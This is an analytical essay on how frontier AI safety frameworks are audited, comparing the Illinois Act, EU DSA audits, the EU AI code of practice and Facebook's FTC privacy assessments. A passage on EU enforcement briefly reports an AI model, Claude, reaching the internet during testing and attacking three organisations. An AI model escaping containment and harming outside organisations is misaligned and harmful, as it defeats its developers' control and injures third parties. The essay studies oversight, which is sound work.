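| Promise about testing | Test the model every month, using a version that does not refuse | Test the model "periodically, as appropriate" |
| Promise about outsiders | Outside specialists attack the safeguards for 200 hours before release | The company "may consult" outside experts |
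| What the developer did | 10 monthly tests out of 12, and 150 hours of attacks | One test, and no outside experts |
| What the auditor finds | Two deviations | No deviations |
| Maximum penalty | $4 million | Nothing |

The first developer did ten times as much testing and hired outsiders to attack its safeguards, but it has the worse audit report. (The $4 million assumes that a court treats the two deviations as separate violations, at $1 million and $3 million.)

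The Act softens this result a little. The auditor could conclude that the first developer "substantially complied", and might not consider two missed tests a material deviation. But the penalty clause applies to any failure to comply with the framework, and severity affects only the amount of the penalty. The developer's lawyers would probably suggest changing "every month" to "regularly", which the Act allows as long as the developer publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic loosened its own testing schedule in 2024, though partly for better reasons.

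Schwab would require four kinds of assessment: an audit of compliance with the framework, an independent replication of the developer's capability tests, adversarial testing of its safeguards, and a judgement of whether the framework is adequate. The first is the only one that Illinois clearly requires. Schwab considers the last "arguably the most important" and also the hardest to put into practice, because there is no authoritative standard.

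### Three replies

One reply is that publication exposes weak promises. Customers, journalists and rival companies can read both frameworks, and researchers can score them, as Stelling and colleagues did. A developer that weakens its framework also has to defend the change in public. This constrains companies that care about their reputation for safety. Publication is less helpful to people who read only the summary of an audit, since "no deviations" sounds better than "two deviations". An auditor could help them by stating that some promises were too vague to test.

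The Act specifies the topics a developer's framework must cover, but not the standards it must meet. The framework must address capability thresholds and the security of model weights, for example. But a company that says it "may consult" outside experts has arguably described how it approaches using them. The Illinois list is almost identical to the one in SB 53. According to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

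Illinois could have made the minimum more useful without setting any technical standard. Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill required developers to state their commitments in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had kept them. Under that rule, the auditor could have reported the phrase "periodically, as appropriate" as a breach in itself. The NYU Stern Center wants developers to write frameworks concrete enough to audit, but the Illinois Act does not require this.

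The best reply is that legislators do not yet know what technical standards to write. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer developed the general argument in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government can require a particular technology, such as a filter on a chimney, or a particular result, such as a limit on emissions. It can also require a company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan, which they call management-based regulation. In food safety, one of their examples, processors have to identify where food could become contaminated and monitor those points.

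It makes sense to require a specific technology when companies are similar enough for it to suit them all, and to require a result when the government can measure it. According to Coglianese and Lazer, management-based regulation can work better when companies differ and results are hard to measure. Results are especially hard to measure in frontier AI. A year without a catastrophe does not show that a developer's safeguards were good, and experts still disagree about which tests would. Developers also know more about their own models than legislators do.

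This is a good argument for letting developers draft their own rules, but a weaker one for having nobody judge the result. Coglianese and Lazer themselves noted that what counts as good management is often ambiguous, and that this kind of regulation entangles government with companies more than other kinds do. The Illinois Act creates very little of that entanglement. The state's emergency management agency will receive summaries and redacted audit reports, but the Act gives it no power to reject a weak framework.

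Schwab also disagrees about the order of events. Legislators could require auditors to judge adequacy now and let a regulator work out the minimum criteria later. This would create a reason to develop the criteria, but in the meantime auditors would have to reach verdicts on which experts may not agree. A milder version would require auditors to report weaknesses in a framework, without penalties for those weaknesses. Developers would then gain less from writing a weak framework.

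### Supporters and opponents

SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring, and on the day the House voted, it published a governance framework designed to fit the California, New York and Illinois laws. Both companies already had published frameworks and experience with outside reviewers, so the audit should take them less effort than it would take a developer starting from nothing.

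Three technology industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, arguing that the audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Auditors are in short supply, and Latham & Watkins expects the Act's rules on competence and independence to narrow the choice considerably at first.

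The NYU Stern Center considers the industry groups' argument weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and a legal requirement will itself create demand for auditors and methods. The Center also points out that a compliance audit does not depend on agreed safety standards, because the auditor checks the developer against its own framework.

That last point answers the industry groups' objection but strengthens Schwab's. If an auditor sticks closely to the developer's framework, the missing standards matter less, but the result depends more on how much the developer chose to promise. The Center accepts this trade-off for now, calling the accountability "real, if modest", but wants other states to go further and set substantive standards for an adequate framework.

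The Trump administration opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement may make the Illinois Act more exposed to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws. The federal government had not challenged either of those laws by the time the Illinois Act passed. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. This review would not meet the Act's conditions for a federal substitute because it is voluntary and includes no audits. Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker defended state legislation by saying that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act.

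Starting in January 2029, the Illinois emergency management agency must report to legislators every year and can recommend changes to the law. The first audit reports may be available by then.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would fix some of the weaknesses. The bill, introduced in May by Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also introduced the original RAISE bill, would require a yearly outside check of whether a developer follows its framework. The verifier would also report where the framework needs more "clarity and detail" and whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk are inconsistent with the verifier's findings. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, and officials could inspect the full report without redactions.

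Under that bill, the weak framework in the example would no longer get a clean report, because the verifier would have to point out that "periodically, as appropriate" is too vague to check. The developer could respond by promising to test its model once a year. The verifier would then have nothing further to report, since the bill does not require it to assess whether one test a year is enough.

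## European law: auditors and regulators who judge effectiveness

The European Union already requires auditors to judge whether safeguards work at large social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Illinois will not require its auditors of AI developers to do the same. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, makes the largest services hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The first reports appeared in late 2024 and provide some evidence of how auditors behave when the law requires them to judge effectiveness.

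*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) summarises the duties of online services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. They must identify and assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children (Article 34), and mitigate those risks (Article 35). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a search engine.

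### What the auditors must conclude

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Some of the required checks are procedural, such as whether the company assessed its risks on time and kept the documents. Others are substantive, such as whether the company appropriately identified its risks and judged their probability and severity. Auditors must also analyse whether its mitigation measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how the company dealt with each risk before and after it introduced a measure.

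For each duty, the auditor concludes that the company complied ("positive"), that it complied but could improve ("positive with comments"), or that it did not comply ("negative"). A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors need "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, for any of these conclusions. If they cannot reach it, they have to explain why.

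Another rule in the regulation limits auditors' own judgment of effectiveness by having them base their audit criteria on the benchmarks that the company itself uses to monitor compliance. Facebook, for example, interprets a duty to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way as a 72-hour deadline. If an auditor finds that Facebook met this deadline but thinks 72 hours is too slow, the regulation's preamble calls for a conclusion of "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance. The auditor could instead give a negative conclusion on the grounds that the benchmark is based on a misreading of the law, but that would mean telling the client's lawyers that they are wrong.

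If the Commission notified OpenAI in August, the first audit of ChatGPT under these rules will cover a period starting around December 2026, and the auditor will have until about the end of 2027 to complete the report.

### The first audits

John Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, reviewed all 19 audit reports from the first round in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). He found that auditors mostly checked only procedure when they assessed the duties on systemic risk. They looked at whether a company had documented its process, linked each risk to a mitigation measure, and produced paperwork that broadly matched the law. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits.

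Their recommendations were procedural too. The DSA requires a fresh risk assessment before a company launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. In the audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one. They did not say that any particular launch should have triggered an assessment. To say that, they would have had to judge what counts as critical.

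EY's audit of YouTube shows how an auditor can examine a risk assessment without judging it. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasons behind YouTube's risk scores, but finds no indication in the audit report that EY questioned them or formed its own view of the risks. EY also declined to give any assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", saying that algorithms may not work consistently as intended. Holznagel reasonably sees this as a reason to test them. An auditor of frontier AI who followed EY's example would review a developer's safety case but give no assurance about the model.

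In its audit of Facebook, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on assessing risks, mitigating them and protecting children. EY reasoned that the Commission's ongoing investigation of Facebook might produce significant evidence against the company. It added that Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors of Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress also withheld conclusions on systemic risk.

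Albert traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms, and suspects that the firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The stated reason has some merit because the Commission may well have documents that an auditor has not seen. But an auditor only has to reach a high level of confidence based on evidence it could obtain, and the same objection would apply to any audit that a regulator might later follow up. Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a provision because it is under investigation.

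Where EY did reach conclusions about Facebook, its audit criteria were mostly the words of the law, supplemented by Facebook's own definitions. EY's contract with Facebook stated that EY would not provide legal interpretations, but many of the duties mean little until somebody interprets them. For instance, the largest platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook users could not switch to such a feed permanently. EY reported no problem, and Holznagel suggests that it had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

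### X replaces its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, received the most critical audit of the first round. In *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI Consulting gave conclusions on X's systemic risk duties even though the Commission was investigating X on the same subject. FTI was the only auditor in that round to give a negative conclusion on these duties.

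Albert points out that many of FTI's objections were procedural. X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, advertising, content moderation and use of data affected its risks. It said it had assessed its data-related risks in a separate document, but could not produce it. But FTI also challenged X's reasoning about a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a mitigation measure, while FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up might also create risk. A reviewer who only checked that X had matched each risk with a measure would have had no reason to raise this objection.

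X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hired a different auditor, BDO. In its report for August 2024 to June 2025 (X, 2025), BDO followed the industry guidance and withheld conclusions on duties under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and Albert notes that some other EU audit rules require such changes to protect independence. But by changing auditors, X got a report without negative conclusions on systemic risk, even though BDO had not found that X had fixed the problems.

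### Later audits

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round of audits. KPMG audits some of these services, so it has an interest in the subject. The table compares two open-ended duties with two that are easier to check.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
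| Take effective mitigation measures | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Promptly notify people of decisions on content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were willing to fail their clients on a specific rule. They gave far more negative conclusions on notifying people than on mitigating risk, where 9% amounts to about two services. This is probably because an auditor can easily prove that a notification was missing or late, whereas proving that a measure is ineffective takes a standard and often an experiment. Companies may instead have been worse at sending notifications.

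The overall opinions are even less informative, because 19 of the 23 were negative. A single failure makes the overall opinion negative, so a service with a few late notifications gets the same result as one that has ignored a serious risk to children.

Observers also disagree about whether the underlying work improved. KPMG wrote that companies' risk frameworks had "matured", but criticised their documentation and lack of measurable controls. *From First to Second Iteration*, a study by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD of how platforms handle risks to elections and public debate, found no substantive change in the companies' second set of reports. Both could be right, because a company can improve its documentation without changing its product.

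The newest round, published in late 2026, contains a clearer judgement. Pornhub refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had assessed the risk and explained its choice, so FTI disagreed with the substance of its decision.

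Auditors also had more guidance by then. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which say, for example, that letting users declare their own age is not enough. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) predicted that companies could use the guidelines as benchmarks and that auditors could challenge companies on that basis. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines. The guidelines don't fully explain FTI's conclusion, since FTI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, but they give other auditors something firmer to rely on.

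A legal duty to judge effectiveness has therefore produced only a few such judgements. Missing standards partly explain this, as they do for frontier AI. They cannot be the whole explanation, because FTI worked under the same law as the other auditors and was willing to reach conclusions that they avoided. X and Pornhub may also have been worse than other platforms. A law that only allowed auditors to comment on effectiveness would probably produce even fewer conclusions.

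### The code of practice for AI developers

For frontier AI, the EU gives auditors a smaller role. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

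In the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to writing a safety framework and assessing it at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. The developer assesses adequacy by considering whether the framework suits the risks of its models, taking into account how it expects to develop and release them over the next 12 months. It assesses adherence separately, recording any failures to follow the framework, the reasons for them and what it will do about them.

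The separation is useful because it prevents a good record of adherence from being treated as a judgement of adequacy. But the developer makes both assessments itself. It must also assign someone to give its board assurance that its risk management is adequate, and it uses outside assurance for this only where appropriate. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the framework and a report on each model, but the developer does not need the Office's approval before releasing a model.

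Outsiders have a firmer role in testing models. In addition to running its own tests, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe, for that risk, as an earlier model that has been through the full assessment. The second is for a developer that looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. That developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

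This is almost the reverse of Anthropic's annual review. Under the code, the hypothetical developer that recorded 40% instead of 62% would need outside evaluators, who would have a good chance of finding the higher score. But if it skipped a promised internal review, no outsider would be responsible for noticing.

The exceptions could matter a lot in practice. The developer decides whether a new model is as safe as an old one, using tests that may suffer from the same weak elicitation. Few organisations can test frontier models rigorously, so a developer may be able to say truthfully that it looked for an evaluator, as the code requires, and found none.

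### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than in Illinois.

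The EU may first use these powers in response to the hacking incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies.

By early December, the Commission had only sent requests for information. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

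It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the two incidents, since the Act exempts research and both occurred during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That seems a sensible reading of the law's purpose, since real organisations were hacked, even if the test was not meant to reach them. But if the exemption applies, the Commission may have no power over some of the most serious risks from frontier AI, which can arise before a developer releases anything.

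In a formal investigation, the Commission might have to decide whether the companies' risk assessments and containment were good enough. An auditor who checked only compliance would ask whether the companies had followed their own rules for test environments, and could find that they had.

### Auditors for compliance, authorities for adequacy

European practice suggests that a private auditor could check whether a company did what it promised, while a public authority judges whether that was enough. The European Commission has already arranged something close to this for X. In December 2025, it fined the company €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules. X then proposed changes to its advertising archive and to researchers' access to data. The Commission accepted the plan, and an outside auditor will assess the changes. X must follow every recommendation the auditor makes, which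 it declined to do with FTI's.

The best argument for this arrangement is legitimacy. Judging adequacy partly means deciding how much risk the public should bear. When FTI rejected Pornhub's case against age verification, it was weighing the protection of children against the privacy of adults. Neither accounting and consulting firms nor evaluators who understand models very well have a special right to settle that question. A public authority acts under a law that elected representatives passed, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

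An authority is also harder to remove than an auditor. X could replace an auditor it disagreed with, but it has no alternative to the Commission. Large platforms pay an annual fee for their supervision, but they can't withhold it over a finding they dislike.

The Commission can enforce its judgments, whereas FTI could only recommend that X change its practices. It has fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. It can also publish guidelines, as it did for the protection of minors, so that each auditor doesn't have to invent a standard. An auditor could use similar guidelines on elicitation to find a developer's tests inadequate without relying only on personal opinion.

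The weaknesses of this system are limited capacity and delay. KPMG counted 58 requests for information under the DSA by early 2026, which had led to 15 investigations. The Commission had concluded three of these, one with a fine and two with binding commitments. The fine on X came two years after the investigation began and covered only transparency, leaving the questions about systemic risk open. An authority that answers to the public is also exposed to political pressure. Albert attributes the slow pace partly to the law's complexity and partly to the expected backlash from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

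Two years is a long time in frontier AI. Anthropic had a more capable model before METR finished reviewing five pages about the previous one. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators were at OpenAI within weeks, whereas the Commission sent its questions in October. The Commission can appoint outside experts to speed up its work, but it would be hiring from the same small group of organisations as everyone else.

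Public authorities can also disagree about adequacy. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, found X's plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). The Commission approved the plan anyway and promised to monitor it closely. The technical question is no easier when a public body has the authority to decide it.

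A strict division of labour also leaves the public without a verdict while the authority investigates. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in May 2024. In the report published later that year, EY therefore withheld its conclusion on how well Facebook protected children. The Commission announced in April 2026 that Facebook and Instagram had failed to keep younger children off their services, as The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law* reported. For more than a year, neither EY nor the Commission gave a verdict on a question that both had a duty to examine.

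It would be better for auditors to test whether safeguards work and publish what they find, even during an investigation, and for the authority to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and what the company has to change. This is close to the Commission's own audit rules, which describe audits as a source of information for regulators. It would also give an understaffed authority evidence it might not have time to collect. If auditors of AI developers instead adopted the European Contact Group's approach, a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would give them a reason to stop giving conclusions on how well that company contains its models.

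## Facebook's privacy assessments before Cambridge Analytica

In 2012, twelve years before the first DSA audits, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to maintain a privacy programme and to have outsiders assess every two years, for twenty years, whether its safeguards worked. PwC did the first three assessments and found the privacy controls effective each time. It issued the third in April 2017, more than a year after Facebook had confirmed that a researcher had passed data derived from its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

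### What the order required

The FTC's first charge against Facebook concerned apps' access to user data. Even if a user restricted a profile to "Only Friends", an app installed by one of those friends could read the user's birthday, hometown, photos and more. Facebook data later reached Cambridge Analytica through the same kind of access.

The order, which appears in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, required Facebook to identify foreseeable privacy risks and to design, test and adjust reasonable controls for them. The assessor had to list the controls, explain why they were appropriate to Facebook's size and the sensitivity of its data, and certify that they were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. This goes well beyond procedural compliance, because deciding whether controls are "appropriate" and "effective" requires judging their adequacy. In letters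 to members of the public, the FTC (2012) called the assessments "privacy audits".

Facebook chose the assessor, subject to approval by an FTC official. The order required the assessor to follow procedures "generally accepted in the profession" but set no audit criteria. It also required each assessment to certify that the controls were effective, rather than determine whether they were. Read literally, the order left an assessor who thought the controls were ineffective with no way to write a compliant report.

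### How the assessments worked

Facebook first described its privacy programme. Its management then made assertions, which are general statements about what the programme does, and listed the controls that supported each one. Facebook (2015) counted nine assertions and 61 controls in a letter to the FTC. PwC tested the controls, recorded each test and its result, and gave an opinion on the whole programme.

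One control, for example, dealt with the privacy risks of buying other companies. PwC could check whether Facebook had assessed the risks of its recent acquisitions and whether any controls it had applied to those companies worked.

Facebook's assessments were what accountants call attestations. Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, examined the public versions of the Facebook and Google assessments in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). She objected mainly that management chooses the criteria, and cited a security expert who had compared a similar certificate to an athlete clearing a high-jump bar the athlete had designed. Facebook told the FTC that it had used a detailed set of privacy principles from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants as a benchmark, but Gray found little trace of them in its assertions.

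The order required an explanation of why the controls were appropriate, which should have stopped Facebook from setting its standards too low. But in the passage Gray quotes, the assessor, PwC, mostly repeated the order's wording and added that Facebook's management had developed the criteria. PwC may have said more in pages the public cannot read.

The word "test" can mislead because, as Gray points out, auditors may use it to mean asking an employee whether a control exists. Hoofnagle similarly complained in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* that policymakers wrongly think these assessments are as rigorous as a formal audit.

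### What PwC concluded and what Facebook knew

PwC's third assessment, which covered February 12, 2015 to February 11, 2017, concluded that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) reported that the public version had 54 pages, more than half of them completely blacked out.

Most of the dates below come from a complaint by the US markets regulator, the SEC (2019), which accused Facebook of misleading investors and set out when the data transfers happened.

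| Date | The data, and what Facebook knew | PwC's assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Summer and early autumn 2014 | Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, has about 270,000 people recruited to install a personality-test app, which also collects their friends' data | Falls in the 2013–15 period |
| February 2015 | Kogan is still transferring data to Cambridge Analytica | One period ends and the next begins |
| May 2015 | Kogan has passed on data about some 30 million American users | Falls in the 2015–17 period |
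| December 2015 | *The Guardian* reports the scheme. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirm to Facebook that he transferred personality scores, and Facebook tells them to delete the scores | |
| June 2016 | Kogan certifies that he also passed on names, birthdays and "likes" | |
| April 2017 | Cambridge Analytica certifies that it received this data and has deleted it | PwC dates its report April 12 |
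| March 2018 | Facebook discloses the breach | |

(Estimates of the scale vary. The FTC (2019) put the number of friends whose data the app harvested at 50 to 65 million, and press reports gave a total of up to 87 million people.)

According to the SEC, more than 30 Facebook employees, including senior managers in the legal and privacy groups, learned of the breach. So when PwC issued its opinion, people responsible for privacy at Facebook already knew of a very large failure during the period under review.

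### Why the assessments missed it

Four explanations are plausible: the scope excluded the risk, the controls were badly designed, PwC relied too much on management, or Facebook withheld information.

The evidence for a scope problem is fairly weak. PwC left out companies that Facebook had bought but still ran independently, but Kogan's app ran on Facebook itself. The order also covered the unauthorised disclosure of users' information, whoever received it. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reported that PwC's first assessment contained a caveat about device makers, so PwC had looked at some outsiders' access. The one relevant gap arose because the order tied the assessment to the privacy programme. PwC had to say whether the programme protected users' data, but not whether Facebook was telling users the truth about their settings.

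Poor design explains much more. Until April 2015, Facebook let existing apps collect data about the friends of people who installed them. Kogan's app was therefore allowed to collect this data, and he broke Facebook's rules only by passing it on. Facebook had little in place to stop him. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleged that Facebook generally did not vet developers, who only had to tick a box agreeing to its terms, that it did not systematically track the data they took, and that the money a developer brought in influenced how it enforced its rules. Facebook settled without admitting or denying these allegations, but nobody disputes that it had let apps collect friends' data, which the FTC had complained about in 2012.

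PwC clearly relied on Facebook's management for its criteria, so badly designed controls could pass. It is much less clear that PwC also took management's word for the facts. Its report had a section on the tests it performed, but outsiders cannot tell how many of them went beyond interviews.

Facebook probably withheld something too. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook never told the assessor about its uneven enforcement against developers. It is unknown whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, and CBS News and the Los Angeles Times both noted that the public report does not settle this. *The Guardian* had published the story in the middle of the assessment period, so even if Facebook kept quiet, an assessor who followed the news about its client could have asked about it.

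Concealment of the breach may help to explain PwC's favourable opinion in 2017, but it cannot explain the favourable opinion in PwC's second assessment. Kogan recruited his app's users in 2014, during the period that assessment covered. By the SEC's account, Facebook learned of the transfers only in December 2015, so it could not have been concealing them from PwC when that period ended.

The evidence therefore best supports a combination of two explanations, poorly designed controls and PwC's reliance on Facebook's management. The weak controls let the data out, and PwC did not object because it tested Facebook against a list that Facebook had written. Withheld information probably contributed to the failure, especially if PwC was never told how Facebook treated developers who broke the rules.

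### Would a wider scope have caught it?

Even if the FTC had told PwC in 2014 to cover everything connected with app developers, PwC could have reached the same opinion using the same method. It would have found that Facebook banned developers from selling users' data, required them to accept that rule, and had a team, Developer Operations, to deal with violations. PwC could have added these three controls to its list and passed them all.

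Gray thought an assessment should map where personal data comes from, where it goes and who can use it, and she found no sign of such maps in the public reports. An assessor could also have built a small app, persuaded a few volunteers to install it and recorded what it received about their friends. Either method would have had a better chance of showing that apps were receiving data about friends who had not approved them.

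This kind of test would also have caught a problem that was entirely within Facebook's systems. Facebook had announced that apps would lose access to friends' data by April 2015. According to the Justice Department, the company privately let dozens of developers keep that access, some of them until June 2018. An assessor who compared the announcement with the access logs could have found those exceptions during the 2015–17 assessment.

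Kogan's sale of the data would have been harder to find because it took place outside Facebook. If a million developers had access and an assessor investigated 100 at random, the chance of picking Kogan would have been one in 10,000. Even without finding Kogan, the assessor would have had reason enough to withhold a favourable opinion if nobody at Facebook could say what those 100 developers had done with the data.

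The FTC could have pressed PwC on this too. Instead, after the 2015 and 2017 assessments, it asked how each had dealt with Facebook's acquisitions. PwC addressed its replies to Facebook, its client, and left Facebook to forward them to the FTC.

### What the 2019 order changed

Facebook and the government agreed on a new order in July 2019, and a court approved it in April 2020. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) fixed many of the weaknesses in the old assessments.

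| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Certify that the controls are effective | Determine whether Facebook has implemented the programme, assess how effective each part is, and identify gaps or weaknesses |
| Evidence | Generally accepted procedures | Name the documents, samples, tests and interviews, and explain why they are sufficient |
| Management's assertions | No limit | No finding may rely primarily on them |
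| Information for the assessor | No specific duty | Facebook must disclose all material facts |
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chooses and the FTC approves | Facebook chooses, and both the FTC and an independent committee of the board approve |
| Removal of the assessor | No rule | Only with the committee's approval |

The assessor also meets the board committee every quarter, partly without management present. If the FTC asks for the assessor's documents, the assessor must hand them over within ten days and cannot refuse on grounds of confidentiality.

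Facebook must now report to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users. Under that rule, Facebook would have had to tell PwC, its assessor, about Cambridge Analytica by about mid-January 2016. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC.

The new order also specifies some of the controls, so the assessor now has criteria that Facebook did not write. Facebook must monitor developers with manual reviews and automated scans, and it may not consider their commercial value when it punishes violations. It must also have each developer certify every year that they follow the rules. The certification requirement is the least convincing of these controls, since Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had given Facebook an incomplete account of the data in December 2015.

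### The first results

Protiviti, a consulting firm, carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering six months from October 2020. In a letter accompanying the report of more than 230 pages, Facebook (2021) emphasised Protiviti's finding that the company had the "key foundational elements" of an effective programme, but acknowledged that the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses. Protiviti called the remaining shortfalls "substantial", according to MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*.

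That is more informative than PwC's 2017 opinion. But the difference doesn't show that Protiviti was a tougher assessor, since the order required it to look for weaknesses and the programme was only six months old. Outsiders can't judge the quality of the work either. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* described a public version so heavily redacted that even the numbers of documents and interviews were missing. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, said the FTC had decided on the redactions, with input from Meta and the assessor, to protect confidential commercial information.

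After another investigation, the FTC asked Meta to show why the agency should not tighten the order again, and published the changes it wanted in its *Proposed Decision and Order*. Meta (2024) replied that it had "more than satisfied" every requirement for the privacy programme. Most of the evidence in the public version of that reply is also blacked out.

### Checking the system instead of the activity

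Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described this kind of failure in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that as organisations grew too large and complex for auditors to inspect their work directly, auditors began inspecting the organisations' own systems of control, which he called the "control of control". An organisation then has a reason to produce whatever an auditor can check, such as policies, committees and records, while the activity that first worried people may go unexamined.

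In June 2015, the FTC asked how the assessment had dealt with Facebook's acquisitions. That year, Facebook introduced a control on acquisitions, and PwC tested it. When the FTC asked about acquisitions again in 2017, Facebook could cite the page of PwC's report that described the control. The control may well have been useful, but the exchange was about the privacy programme and did not require anyone to find out where users' data had gone.

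One reply to Power is that an auditor of a company as large as Facebook has to examine the system that is supposed to control data transfers, because nobody could follow every transfer. By 2018, Facebook had more than 2.2 billion monthly users, and millions of developers had been able to collect their data. On this view, the fault lay in weak criteria and shallow tests, both of which a regulator can improve. Gray partly agreed, since she thought a well-designed attestation with enough detail would look very much like an audit.

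The reply is right that systems need to be checked, but it doesn't refute Power's argument. Facebook listed the foundations that Protiviti had found in place, naming a board committee, accountable senior executives, a management forum and a dedicated privacy organisation, all of which are parts of a control system. The public still cannot tell from the assessment whether developers misuse less data than they did in 2014.

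Homewood and colleagues' control method would also let an AI developer write its own controls, but the reviewer would report any that are missing. At Facebook, a reviewer could have reported the lack of a check on app developers before they got access to users' data.

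## The Nimrod safety case: a failed judgement of adequacy

PwC tested Facebook against a list of controls that Facebook had written. A safety case should be harder to pass, because the reviewer can reject the argument as well as the evidence. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) completed a safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft in March 2005, with an independent adviser to review it. Eighteen months later, a Nimrod caught fire in the air because of a hazard listed in the safety case, and all 14 people on board died.

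### What a safety case has to show

A safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer usually prepares it before a major decision and an independent party reviews it. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other dangerous industries followed.

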